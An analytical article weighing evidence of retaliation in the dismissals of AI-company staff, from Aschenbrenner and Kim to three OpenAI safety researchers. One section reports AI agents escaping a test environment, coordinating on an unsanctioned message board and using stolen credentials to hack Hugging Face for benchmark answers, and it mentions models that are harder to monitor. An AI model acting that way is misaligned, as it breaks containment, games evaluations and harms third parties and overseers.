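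Musk threatened a "thermonuclear lawsuit" against Media Matters, a liberal-leaning media watchdog that had reported on major brands' ads appearing beside neo-Nazi content. X sued in a Texas federal court in November 2023. Breyer cited the threat and the suit as further support for his view that X sought to punish critics. But the threat is ambiguous, because a company that sincerely believes a report is false may be just as angry as one that wants to suppress the truth.

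Bloomberg Law's *Media Matters' Delay in Suing X Troubles Ninth Circuit Judges* (2025) describes X's claims against Media Matters as defamation. A defamation claim lets a court examine whether the report was accurate, a question X had largely avoided in the CCDH case. Media Matters also had less chance of an early dismissal, because the federal appeals court that covers Texas had held that the state's anti-SLAPP law does not apply in federal court.

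By November 2025, X and Media Matters were before the Ninth Circuit over where X could sue. Media Matters relied on a contractual right to have X's cases heard in San Francisco, but the judges were concerned that Media Matters had waited 15 months to use that right. A ruling on venue would not establish why X had sued.

### What the FTC and the court could see

Neither authority relied on the company's internal messages, but each had information or powers that the public lacked:

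- **The FTC** could say with authority how it interpreted its own order. It also knew what Facebook had told it privately, including that the company had not mentioned its plan to cite the order.
- **Breyer** could question X's lawyers and require them to defend the complaint. That was how he obtained their concession about damages and their explanation for not alleging defamation. He ruled before discovery, the stage at which the two sides must exchange evidence, so he had no emails showing how X had decided to sue.

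## Three disputed dismissals at OpenAI and xAI, 2024 to 2026

Three dismissals at OpenAI and xAI are in dispute, and no judge is known to have questioned either company's lawyers about its motives, as Judge Breyer questioned X's lawyers about why it had sued. Leopold Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him it had dismissed him because of a security memo. Ryan Beiermeister opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT, and OpenAI dismissed her over an allegation of sex discrimination that she denies. Devin Kim is suing xAI, alleging that it dismissed him for raising safety concerns about its Grok chatbot.

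### Aschenbrenner and the security memo

OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner in April 2024. He had worked on its superalignment team, which was looking for ways to control AI systems more capable than people. The Information reported, citing one person with knowledge of the matter, that OpenAI had dismissed him and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. It was not clear what they had leaked, but The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* speculated that it was news of Q*, an OpenAI reasoning project.

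Aschenbrenner gave his side in a podcast interview that June, which Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* summarises. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI needed to protect its model weights and research secrets from espionage, especially by the Chinese Communist Party, and had shared it with the board after a major security incident. He said the human resources department then gave him a formal warning for sharing it and told him that worrying about Chinese espionage was racist and unconstructive.

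OpenAI later went through his communications and questioned him, including about his team's "loyalty to the company", according to Transformer's *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*. By his account, OpenAI told him when it fired him that the security memo was "the reason this is a firing and not a warning".

The alleged leak was a brainstorming document about preparing for artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that is generally smarter than humans. Aschenbrenner told the podcast that he had removed the confidential parts before sending the document to three outside researchers for feedback, NDTV reported. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for AGI in 2027 or 2028, which he said reflected the team's public mission. It also accused him of not being forthcoming about who had received the document, and of discussing policy with outsiders in ways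 it disliked.

OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal, according to NDTV.

### How much an alleged admission is worth

If OpenAI did make the remark about the memo, it would be unusually strong evidence, because it suggests that OpenAI would have given Aschenbrenner only a warning for the leak but for the memo. The dismissal could then be retaliation even if the leak was a real breach.

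But the remark could also have meant that the leak was Aschenbrenner's second offence, since OpenAI had already warned him over the memo. Employers often dismiss people for a second offence when they would only have given a warning for the first. On this reading, the important question is whether the warning was justified. OpenAI could argue that it objected to how he had raised the issue and not to the issue itself, and Aschenbrenner conceded that he could have been more diplomatic. The memo and the written warning would help to settle this, but neither is public.

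Outsiders also have only Aschenbrenner's report of the remark. Suppose managers make a remark like this in 20 per cent of retaliatory dismissals and 1 per cent of ordinary ones. A recording of the remark would then have a likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose that every employee who hears such a remark reports it, but that 5 per cent of those who don't hear one also report one, because they misunderstood, misremembered or made it up. Such reports would follow 24 per cent of retaliatory dismissals and about 6 per cent of ordinary ones, so a report would have a ratio of about 4. If the false-report rate were 1 per cent, the ratio would be about 10.

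There are some reasons to believe Aschenbrenner. He gave a specific account that OpenAI could have contradicted from its own records, and he acknowledged sharing the document. He also had a reputation to defend. Two months after the dismissal, he published a widely read manifesto on the future of AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he later turned it into the investment thesis for a hedge fund.

OpenAI's response does little to show whether the dismissal was retaliation. Mowshowitz thought it significant that more than a week had passed without a reply, but employers often avoid discussing why they dismissed someone. A denial is also weak evidence, since OpenAI would probably have denied retaliating either way.

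### Other explanations for Aschenbrenner's dismissal

How OpenAI found the leak may matter as much as the leak itself. Aschenbrenner had shared the document about six months earlier, and he said the charge came from a search of all his communications. A thorough search of almost any researcher's messages might turn up a broken rule. If OpenAI searched his because of the memo, it may have enforced a genuine rule that it would never have enforced against a quieter colleague. If it was already investigating leaks and searched many people's messages, the search would be much less suspicious.

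Aschenbrenner said that sharing ideas this way was normal at OpenAI and that several dozen former colleagues had confirmed it. Their experience would be good comparator evidence if they had shared similar material and OpenAI had known about it. Izmailov might be a comparator in OpenAI's favor, because the company dismissed him on the same charge. But the public doesn't know what he allegedly shared or whether he had also raised concerns, and he too had spent time on the safety team.

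Office politics could also explain the dismissal. The Information described Aschenbrenner as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023. Aschenbrenner had declined to sign a staff letter demanding that the board resign, though he said he agreed that it should. OpenAI might have fired him because it associated him with the losing side, which would be punitive but would not be retaliation for the memo.

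Money is a less convincing explanation. Aschenbrenner said OpenAI dismissed him just before he would have become entitled to equity worth nearly $1 million, and Mowshowitz doubted that the timing was a coincidence. But OpenAI offered him the equity if he signed its exit documents, and he refused. A company trying mainly to save money would not have made that offer. OpenAI might have wanted his signature because its exit documents at the time commonly included a promise not to disparage the company.

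### Beiermeister and the discrimination complaint

Beiermeister was OpenAI's vice president in charge of product policy. In October 2025 Altman announced that ChatGPT would get an adult mode for generating erotic content. Beiermeister doubted that OpenAI could reliably block child-exploitation content and keep minors away from adult material, according to Wall Street Journal sources cited in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026). OpenAI dismissed her in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, as Landymore reported in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT’s “Adult Mode”*.

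OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". OpenAI said she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was "not related to any issue she raised while working at the company", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague*.

Aschenbrenner's alleged misconduct was closely connected to his work on safety and security, while Beiermeister's had no obvious connection to adult mode. This makes OpenAI's explanation for dismissing her easier to separate from her criticism, but the explanation could still be false. A company might make an unrelated charge because the employee did something wrong or because it wanted a pretext.

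OpenAI has a strong argument if it received a credible complaint. Employers have a legal duty to take discrimination seriously, and letting Beiermeister's opposition to a product protect her from the consequences would have been unfair to the colleague. The complaint also appears to have involved someone other than the executives who wanted adult mode. If the complaint was a pretext, either that person took part in the deception or someone else used that person's sincere complaint.

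Knowing whether Beiermeister discriminated against her colleague would not establish why OpenAI dismissed her. If she did not, OpenAI might still have honestly believed the complaint, in which case the dismissal was a mistake, not retaliation. If she did, OpenAI might normally have given a warning for similar conduct, and dismissed her only because she was also obstructing a product.

The timing adds little evidence of retaliation. OpenAI dismissed her about three months after the announcement, but the dates of her objections and of the complaint aren't public. Staff argued about adult mode throughout this period, so almost any dismissal of an opponent would have come soon after an objection.

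### Other opponents of adult mode

Many other people opposed adult mode. OpenAI's advisory council on well-being was unanimously against it, and one member warned of a "sexy suicide coach", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. OpenAI's age-estimation system also mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. ChatGPT has 100 million users under 18 each week, so that rate would let through about 12 million of them.

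OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely in March 2026 after objections from staff, advisers and investors, as The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reported. The decision supports Beiermeister's judgement about the product, but it is weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed her two months earlier, because managers can punish someone for advice they later take.

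There are no reports that OpenAI dismissed the other staff who objected. This is evidence against a general policy of punishing opponents, but few of those staff can have had as much influence over the product as Beiermeister, the head of product policy. A better comparison would be with executives who faced similar complaints of discrimination but had not opposed adult mode. If OpenAI had dismissed them too, Beiermeister's opposition would probably not have been a but-for cause of her dismissal. There is no public information about such executives.

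### What an independent investigation would need to establish

No report of an investigation into Beiermeister's dismissal is public. A useful investigation would have to examine OpenAI's decision to dismiss her as well as her conduct. If OpenAI asked an investigator only whether she had discriminated against a colleague, the investigator could answer correctly and still miss retaliation.

The investigator would first need the original complaint, with its date, and a specific account of what Beiermeister allegedly did. A complaint from before October 2025 would be strong evidence that nobody invented it because she opposed adult mode. One made soon after an argument about the product would deserve more scrutiny, especially if a supporter of adult mode had encouraged it. The investigator would also need to interview Beiermeister, the colleague and any witnesses.

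The next step would be to find out who chose dismissal as the penalty. If those people were also responsible for launching adult mode, the investigator should read their messages about her as well as the complaint file. If an outside lawyer recommended dismissal without knowing about her objections, that would be good evidence in OpenAI's favor, unless someone with a grudge chose which facts the lawyer saw.

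An investigator's independence would depend on the terms of the appointment. Findings from an investigator who reported to the executives involved, or who saw only documents they selected, would add little to OpenAI's denial. The investigator's report could omit names to protect the colleague's privacy and still give the sequence of events and the penalties in comparable cases.

### Kim's warnings about Grok

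Much more detail is available about Kim's case because he has sued. His allegations come from *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026), which the law firm Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight filed for him in a California state court on 9 June 2026. A complaint, the document that starts a lawsuit, contains one side's allegations, chosen and arranged by that side's lawyers. No court has yet tested Kim's allegations.

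Kim joined xAI in April 2024, when it had about 30 employees. He built a system for collecting training data and was promoted that December to lead the research tools team. He says that from then on he repeatedly complained about the lack of resources for safety and warned that Grok could help people make bombs or biological weapons. Kim says his supervisor, xAI co-founder Jimmy Ba, replied that "AI safety is useless".

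In June 2025 Kim began studying political and racial bias in Grok with Dan Hendrycks, xAI's safety adviser. The next month Grok praised Hitler in posts on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full-time. He says he found that the latest model systematically discriminated against certain racial groups, and that in August he sent a report on this to xAI's legal department. Ba also received a copy.

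On Friday 12 September, Kim briefed Elon Musk on the project. Kim says Musk questioned whether Ba understood how xAI evaluated its models. On Monday evening, Ba told Kim that the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim called Hendrycks during the meeting, and Hendrycks said there was no basis for the dismissal. Kim and Hendrycks had planned to demonstrate their work to the company's leaders around that week.

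xAI and SpaceX, its parent company, did not immediately respond to requests for comment, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). The filing of the complaint is the latest known stage of the case. No public answer from xAI and no ruling were known by early December.

### Whether California law covers what Kim reported

Kim brings retaliation claims under sections 1102.5 and 98.6 of the Labor Code, along with claims for wrongful dismissal, unfair competition and breach of the implied duty of good faith. California's contributing-factor test would help him, but he must first show that he reported what he reasonably believed was a breach of the law.

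Kim's lawyers cite several laws, some of which fit the case better than others. One is a federal ban on sharing information about weapons in certain circumstances. They say xAI knew, or had reason to know, that some of Grok's users intended violence, which may be hard to show for a chatbot that answers strangers' questions. They also cite a California provision that no one "should be discriminated against" in the design or use of AI, which reads more like a principle than a prohibition. Their consumer-protection theory is simpler. They say Kim believed xAI was misleading customers by presenting a biased and unsafe product as fair and safe.

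Kim sent his findings to the legal department, which helps his case because it suggests he saw them as more than an engineering problem. Section 1102.5 also protects reports that are part of an employee's job, so xAI can't defeat the claim merely by pointing out that it employed him to look for flaws.

His most direct allegation of lawbreaking is that in August 2025 Ba misrepresented a coding model to avoid safety tests required in the European Union. He says Musk had to intervene. The allegation may not help him, because he does not say that he reported the misrepresentation to anyone, and section 1102.5 concerns US laws.

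If Kim's August report qualifies for protection, he should also benefit from the presumption of retaliation in section 98.6, because xAI dismissed him well within 90 days of the report.

### Why Ba dismissed Kim when he did

Kim had been complaining for about nine months, so almost any dismissal would have followed a recent complaint. The planned demonstration is more informative because it was a less common event. If an ordinary dismissal was equally likely in any of the ten or so weeks after Kim moved to the safety team, it had about a 10 per cent chance of falling in the week of the demonstration. If a manager who wanted to silence him had a 50 per cent chance of acting that week, the likelihood ratio is 5. But a manager who honestly thought the project was failing might also have wanted to end it before its leaders presented it. If that raised the chance of an ordinary dismissal that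 week to 25 per cent, the ratio is only 2.

Either ratio holds only if Ba knew about the demonstration. Kim says Ba "preempted" it, but he doesn't explain how Ba learned of the plan or say whether Ba knew what Musk had said on Friday. If Ba did know what Musk had said, he might have dismissed Kim to protect his own standing with Musk. That could still be retaliation, because a manager can punish criticism out of embarrassment as well as hostility to safety.

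Ba's alleged remarks about safety are ambiguous evidence of retaliation. A manager who thinks safety work is useless might close a safety project even if nobody on it had complained, which would be a choice about priorities, however unwise. The remarks would be stronger evidence if Ba had also complained about Kim taking concerns to Musk or the lawyers.

If the project was the problem, xAI could have ended it and moved Kim back to the research tools he had built, which he says were still central to its work. The fact that xAI dismissed him instead supports his account. xAI might answer that it had other people to run those tools, or that Kim had been difficult to work with, but it has not publicly given either explanation.

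Kim also alleges that Ba kept changing the reason for the dismissal. This could be good evidence of pretext, but Kim learned of most of the changes from Hendrycks, who said he had argued with Ba later that evening. Kim's lawyers don't list the different reasons, so it is impossible to tell whether Ba contradicted himself or added detail. Hendrycks could testify about the conversation, but xAI's lawyers would probably point out that he co-founded the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that named Kim its president the week before the suit.

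Finally, Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him partly to stop his equity from vesting. If so, his criticism was not the only reason, though it could still have contributed. xAI could not easily defend the dismissal on that ground, because avoiding a promised payment is unlikely to count as a legitimate reason.

### Why Kim sued when he did

Kim filed the suit on a Tuesday, three days before SpaceX planned to sell shares to the public. Daily Journal's *Former xAI engineer alleges retaliation over AI safety warnings* (2026) reported that the offering was expected to raise about $75 billion, which would be a record. California generally allows at least two years to sue for wrongful dismissal, so Kim had some choice about when to file.

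Kim may have chosen that week to attract publicity or pressure SpaceX to settle, but a plaintiff with a strong claim would have as much reason to do this as one with a weak claim. The timing may also have a more ordinary explanation. SpaceX had bought xAI in February, and the offering was about to put a public price on SpaceX's shares, which could affect the value of the equity Kim says he lost. His reasons for the timing in June 2026 are not evidence of what Ba was thinking in September 2025.

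### What pre-trial disclosure could add

If the case reaches discovery, xAI's records of preparing the dismissal could be especially useful. A human resources representative escorted Kim out and xAI cut off his access to its systems, so someone may have arranged this in advance. If a request to close his accounts was dated 10 September, it would show that Ba had decided before the briefing with Musk, and the timing of the dismissal would be much weaker evidence of retaliation. A request made on Monday, after messages about the briefing, would help Kim's case.

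The stated reason, "not working out," would be more believable if Ba had told colleagues in August that the work was poor, and hard to accept if he had praised it or never looked at it. xAI's treatment of other failing projects would show whether it normally dismissed the people who led them.

Kim would also have to hand over documents, which could show whether he described the problems at the time as breaches of the law and whether the demonstration had a fixed date. The public might never see most of this material, because many employment cases settle before trial.

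### Comparing the evidence in the three cases

| | Aschenbrenner | Beiermeister | Kim |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | After a formal warning over the memo | About three months after OpenAI announced adult mode | One working day after briefing Musk |
| **Stated reason** | Leaking; he has identified the document | Sex discrimination; no details are public | Project "not working out", by his account |
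| **Useful comparators** | Staff who shared similar documents | Executives accused of similar conduct | Leaders of other failing projects |
| **Key documents** | The memo, the warning and notes of the dismissal | The complaint and any investigation file | Messages and personnel records from September 2025 |

The public evidence of retaliation is weakest in Beiermeister's case. She opposed a product and then lost her job, but so far nothing public connects the two events except their order. The evidence against retaliation is also weak, because OpenAI has released no details of the complaint.

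If accurate, Aschenbrenner's and Kim's accounts contain much stronger evidence. Aschenbrenner describes something close to an admission, while Kim describes a sudden dismissal and changing reasons for it. The charge against Aschenbrenner is specific and easier to check than the one against Kim, since anyone who read the document could judge whether it contained confidential information. A vague reason like "not working out" could be a problem for xAI in court, because under California's test the company may have to prove that it would have dismissed Kim anyway. That would be hard without records from the time.

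Kim is also the only one of the three known to have sued, so Ba may have to explain under oath why he dismissed Kim. Nobody at OpenAI is known to face similar questions about Aschenbrenner or Beiermeister.

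## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026

Two and a half years after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, OpenAI was in another dispute over alleged leaks by its safety staff. It had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. The three say the reasons OpenAI gave them were pretexts for punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers.

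### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents, systems that can do long tasks on their own, had escaped from a testing environment. ABC News reported that they had used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. The agents were trying to get the solutions to a cybersecurity benchmark, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

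OpenAI let the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research examine internal records of the attack. Two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days at OpenAI's offices, according to beSpacific's copy of their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack, according to noze's summary, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

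The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, Redwood Research said. It excluded, for example, the agents' use of unsanctioned message boards in training since May. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report. The investigators published their 91-page report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page account, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

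Korbak was METR's technical point of contact at OpenAI during the investigation, and Balesni also worked on it. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

### From the Astra article to the dismissals

On 1 September The Information published an article about a secret technique behind OpenAI's Astra model and concerns that the model was harder to monitor. Developers can look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought. This method becomes less useful if a new model architecture lets the model do more of its reasoning in a form people can't read.

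The three researchers were experts on this problem. Before joining OpenAI they had started a cross-industry paper on it, and Korbak had since investigated why the reasoning of Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. Anyone looking for the article's source would probably have considered them early, whether or not they had leaked anything.

They were also speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. On 10 September Balesni wrote on X that he put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 per cent. The next day Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy that it let him say so. Wang warned about AI that improves itself, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026). On 12 September Altman promised outside evaluators more access to OpenAI.

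The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. A week later the researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, and on 9 October OpenAI defended the dismissals on X.

The timing fits several explanations. The dismissals became public about five weeks after METR's report, a month after the article and three weeks after the September posts. If OpenAI had opened a leak investigation because of the article, the investigation could easily have finished around then. A manager angry about METR's report or the posts might also have needed a few weeks to arrange a dismissal.

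### What the researchers say OpenAI told them

Korbak said he was called into a meeting with OpenAI's head of safety, who told him the company no longer trusted him. According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Korbak said the only reason he heard was "the way I communicated with METR". OpenAI gave no examples and put nothing in writing. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

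Balesni said OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He had been leading work on an agreement between AI companies to keep their models monitorable. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that Balesni had discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked in with his managers and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

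Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access to help with recruiting, and she asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it. IT did not, and the executive's messages kept appearing in her inbox among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident, told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove the access.

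All three denied being the source of The Information's article and said they didn't know who was. They argued that they had no reason to leak because the article undermined their efforts to get companies to limit unmonitorable designs. That is plausible, since rivals may be less willing to negotiate after a public leak. But someone with the same aim might have thought publicity would help, so the argument only modestly reduces the chance that one of them was the source. OpenAI's public statements do not accuse them of being the source.

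### OpenAI's case

OpenAI said on 1 October that its investigation had confirmed the three researchers mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures, breaking "the trust essential to our work". On 9 October it said a "thorough investigation" had found violations of clear policies, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out.

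OpenAI also described a pattern of misconduct to Forlini, and told NPR that the three had violated its policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. If this is true, Korbak's and Wang's accounts each leave out part of what OpenAI found. Both accounts could still be honest, because an employee may know only about the incident a manager mentioned.

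OpenAI has a strong argument that safety staff need to follow information rules at least as closely as anyone else. They see unreleased models, security failures and other companies' proposals. If they share more than they are allowed to, executives may stop showing them this material, which would make the company less safe. OpenAI also had good reason to worry about leaks after The Information's article, even if the three researchers had nothing to do with it.

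OpenAI's public tolerance of criticism also helps its case. In a post of 11 September, Korbak praised the company for letting him criticise it. In an internal memo dated 7 October, the day before the researchers published their letter, a research leader wrote that OpenAI did not dismiss employees for raising concerns and "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. The researchers had asked OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, preserve monitorability and protect open discussion with outside safety researchers. But the memo is weak evidence of motive because it came after the dismissals had caused a controversy.

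OpenAI's explanation has stayed broadly consistent. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quoted an early statement that the three had violated policies on "accessing and handling" sensitive information. The mention of access fits the email incident that Wang later described, so OpenAI probably did not invent that charge in response to the letter.

### How much confidentiality explains

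OpenAI has not publicly said what information the researchers mishandled. Employers often have good reasons for such silence. Describing the information might reveal it, and a detailed accusation could lead to a defamation claim. Publishing personnel records would be unfair to the people in them.

These reasons don't fully explain why OpenAI gave the three so little detail in private. Balesni publicly invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns, and predicted that, because the dismissals were pretextual, it would not. A private letter would not have exposed a secret they already knew, but it could have shown them how OpenAI detects leaks, and they could have used it in a lawsuit. The lack of a written explanation is therefore only weak evidence of pretext.

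Without a written explanation from the day of the dismissal, a later change of reason is harder to detect. If OpenAI accused Korbak in court of something new, he could say that it had changed its reason for dismissing him, and OpenAI could reply that the manager had given only a summary.

The researchers also mentioned rumours inside OpenAI about "a shared board-level memo", which they said nobody had raised with them. If OpenAI dismissed them over such a memo, it should normally have asked them about it first, unless it feared they would destroy evidence. If the memo was only a rumour, it reflects colleagues' speculation and is not evidence of OpenAI's reasons.

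### Separate breaches or a search for grounds

The researchers say OpenAI gave each of them a different reason for the dismissal. This could mean that an investigation had found three separate problems, or that OpenAI had decided to remove the three researchers and then looked for something to accuse each of them of.

Knowing how many people OpenAI investigated would help distinguish these possibilities. Suppose that 20 per cent of staff who regularly work with outside groups have broken an information rule. If OpenAI investigated 15 such people, we would expect it to find about three rule-breakers, and dismissing them would not be suspicious. If it investigated only the three it dismissed, the probability that all three had broken a rule by chance would be less than 1 per cent. That would suggest either that OpenAI already had evidence against them or that it was treating ordinary conduct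 as a breach.

This calculation assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the three acted independently. They knew one another well and shared outside contacts, so they might have broken the same rule in the same way. Later reports of their private messages suggest such a link, and make OpenAI's reasons look less varied than they do in the researchers' accounts.

### The Signal messages

OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), the company found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Greenblatt on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Greenblatt was one of the three people who had investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI's offices.

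Disappearing messages could help someone hide a leak, but security-conscious people also use them routinely. Suppose 90 per cent of people who leaked secrets over Signal would turn them on. If 60 per cent of OpenAI staff who talk to outside safety researchers on Signal without leaking also turn them on, leakers are only 1.5 times as likely as the others to use the setting. If that figure is only 10 per cent, leakers are nine times as likely to use it. OpenAI could estimate the figure by asking its staff, though after these dismissals people might not admit to using the setting.

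The setting might have broken a rule, whatever the messages contained. A company may need its staff to preserve messages about a serious security incident, especially when regulators are likely to ask for them. In that case OpenAI would not have to prove that anyone leaked a secret. It would still have to explain why it chose dismissal as the penalty, and say whether it had clearly told staff to keep such messages.

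As with the search of Aschenbrenner's messages, it also matters whose phones OpenAI checked. If it checked only the phones of people who had criticised the company, and not those of everyone who had worked with METR, it might have missed the same conduct by others.

### When talking to METR could break a rule

Korbak's strongest argument is that OpenAI had made him METR's technical contact, which made close communication part of his job. He and his colleagues also wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies during the investigation because it had never done anything similar. An employee who makes a reasonable judgement under unsettled rules has a good case for being corrected instead of dismissed.

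But he could still have broken a rule. For example, a technical contact might tell an investigator about matters outside the agreed scope, such as the earlier episodes in training. He might also share a file over a personal app, which could keep it out of the company's records. OpenAI's right to redact METR's report did not fully protect the company from such disclosures, because the right covered only what METR published, and the investigators would still know what they had heard.

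The agreement with METR is useful evidence but might not be enough, because it set the limits of the investigation and may not have said what Korbak could discuss with the investigators to help them understand OpenAI's systems. His managers' instructions would be more informative. If his managers had told him to answer METR's questions freely, it would be difficult to justify dismissing him for how he answered. OpenAI's account would be much stronger if they had warned him to stay within the investigation's scope and he had not done so.

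OpenAI's description of its policies as "clear" also needs testing. In the memo, the research leader strongly agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups. A company with clear rules on that subject would have less reason to welcome the recommendation. But OpenAI may have had clear rules about secret information and less clear ones about collaboration, or the research leader may have agreed with the recommendations only in general terms.

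Korbak's account, if accurate, still leaves the motive uncertain. "The way I communicated with METR" might refer to his using a personal app, making an unauthorised disclosure, or giving METR facts that embarrassed OpenAI. In the last case, the dismissal would be retaliation if OpenAI acted because he had reported a safety concern. Balesni's account points more towards retaliation, because a complaint about speaking "too much" to safety organisations seems to concern the contact itself. But he understood the remark as an accusation of leaking, and both men's accounts are one-sided reports of conversations that OpenAI has not confirmed.

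### Secrets that are also safety concerns

Reports describe the allegedly mishandled information differently. According to Nolan, Bloomberg said at least some of the information in the investigation concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. A later report, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), said OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking model designs to an outside expert. OpenAI would have a legitimate reason to protect either, since an attacker could use details of the infrastructure and a rival could copy a model design.

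A model's design can also be the safety problem. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models that people can't monitor. To negotiate such an agreement, he would have had to discuss which designs to avoid. He says he removed sensitive details, but a competitor's experts might still infer from what remained that OpenAI was working on a particular technique. Balesni and OpenAI could therefore have sincerely disagreed about whether he had shared anything secret.

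The best way to test this would be to have an independent expert compare the original and edited documents and judge what a rival might have learned from the edited version. If Balesni's managers had approved the documents before he shared them, OpenAI would have a weak case for dismissing him over their contents, even if they were wrong to approve them.

### The October arrest and the state of OpenAI's security

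On 9 October police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. The Wall Street Journal had reported the three dismissals more than a week before the arrest, although Free Press Journal said they followed it.

The arrest can't have caused the dismissals, but if OpenAI found the device earlier, its executives could already have been worried about spying when they investigated the researchers. The date of its discovery would show whether this is possible. No public evidence connects the researchers with the device, and an accusation against one engineer does not make an accusation against three other people more likely to be true.

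The wider security problems are consistent with both accounts. In the week of the dismissals, OpenAI told more than 100 organisations about misaligned activity by its agents. A company facing so many incidents has a good reason to tighten control of its information. It also has more to lose if outside researchers learn about its failures, and so more reason to resent employees who help them.

In the circumstances, dismissing safety researchers would badly damage OpenAI's reputation, which is slight evidence that its managers thought they had a strong case. But managers who wanted to stop more information from reaching outsiders might also have accepted a few weeks of bad publicity.

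### How OpenAI treated other people

OpenAI employed many other public critics. By the researchers' count, 394 of its employees signed the July petition on "pacing" AI development, a term they credit Wang with coining. There are no reports of OpenAI dismissing large numbers of them. If OpenAI had been dismissing people simply for signing, many more would probably have lost their jobs.

This is good evidence against a general policy of punishing supporters of pacing, but weaker evidence of how OpenAI treated people who did more than sign. The three were unusually close to METR and other outside groups, and their expertise made their criticism harder to discount. OpenAI might have tolerated general warnings about AI while objecting to employees who could explain the company's specific failures to outsiders.

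A better comparison would be with colleagues who worked just as closely with METR but criticised OpenAI less. If those colleagues had also used disappearing messages and OpenAI had only told them to stop, the three would have a strong argument that OpenAI was enforcing the rule selectively. Wang is best compared with assistants and recruiters who kept access to an executive's inbox by mistake. Companies often forget to remove such access, so OpenAI may well have had similar cases.

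The 2024 dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov are of limited use as a comparison because both men had worked on safety. A more useful comparison would be someone with no history of safety criticism who was dismissed for leaking product plans to a rival or a journalist.

Constantin reported that two other OpenAI employees had warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so the models could ship on time. OpenAI's denial would be more believable if these two employees kept their jobs and their standing. Their treatment would be especially informative because events soon proved them right, which can make a warning more embarrassing for the people who ignored it.

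OpenAI also continued to work with METR in November, though the researchers had feared it would use their dismissal to end the relationship. But the company might value an outside evaluator and still object to employees speaking to that evaluator without permission.

### Legal protection and outside inquiries

As of early December, the researchers were not known to have sued. This is very weak evidence that they lacked a case, because OpenAI had dismissed them only about two months earlier, and people can generally file wrongful-dismissal claims much later than that.

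The three researchers would struggle to base a whistleblower claim on their contact with METR. Charlie Bullock, a policy director at the legal research group LawAI, knew of no law protecting disclosures to private safety organisations. He thought the law probably shouldn't protect such disclosures, but added that this did not make the dismissals right. Nolan agreed that the three probably would not qualify for protection, based on what was known.

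The researchers might have a better claim if they had reported a legal violation internally, but their letter does not describe such a report. Their jobs may also have made them covered employees under SB 53, which could protect them if they warned internally of a catastrophic danger.

The 90-day presumption of retaliation could apply if, after early July, one of the researchers had made a report protected by section 1102.5. The whole investigation of the Hugging Face attack took place between early July and the dismissals.

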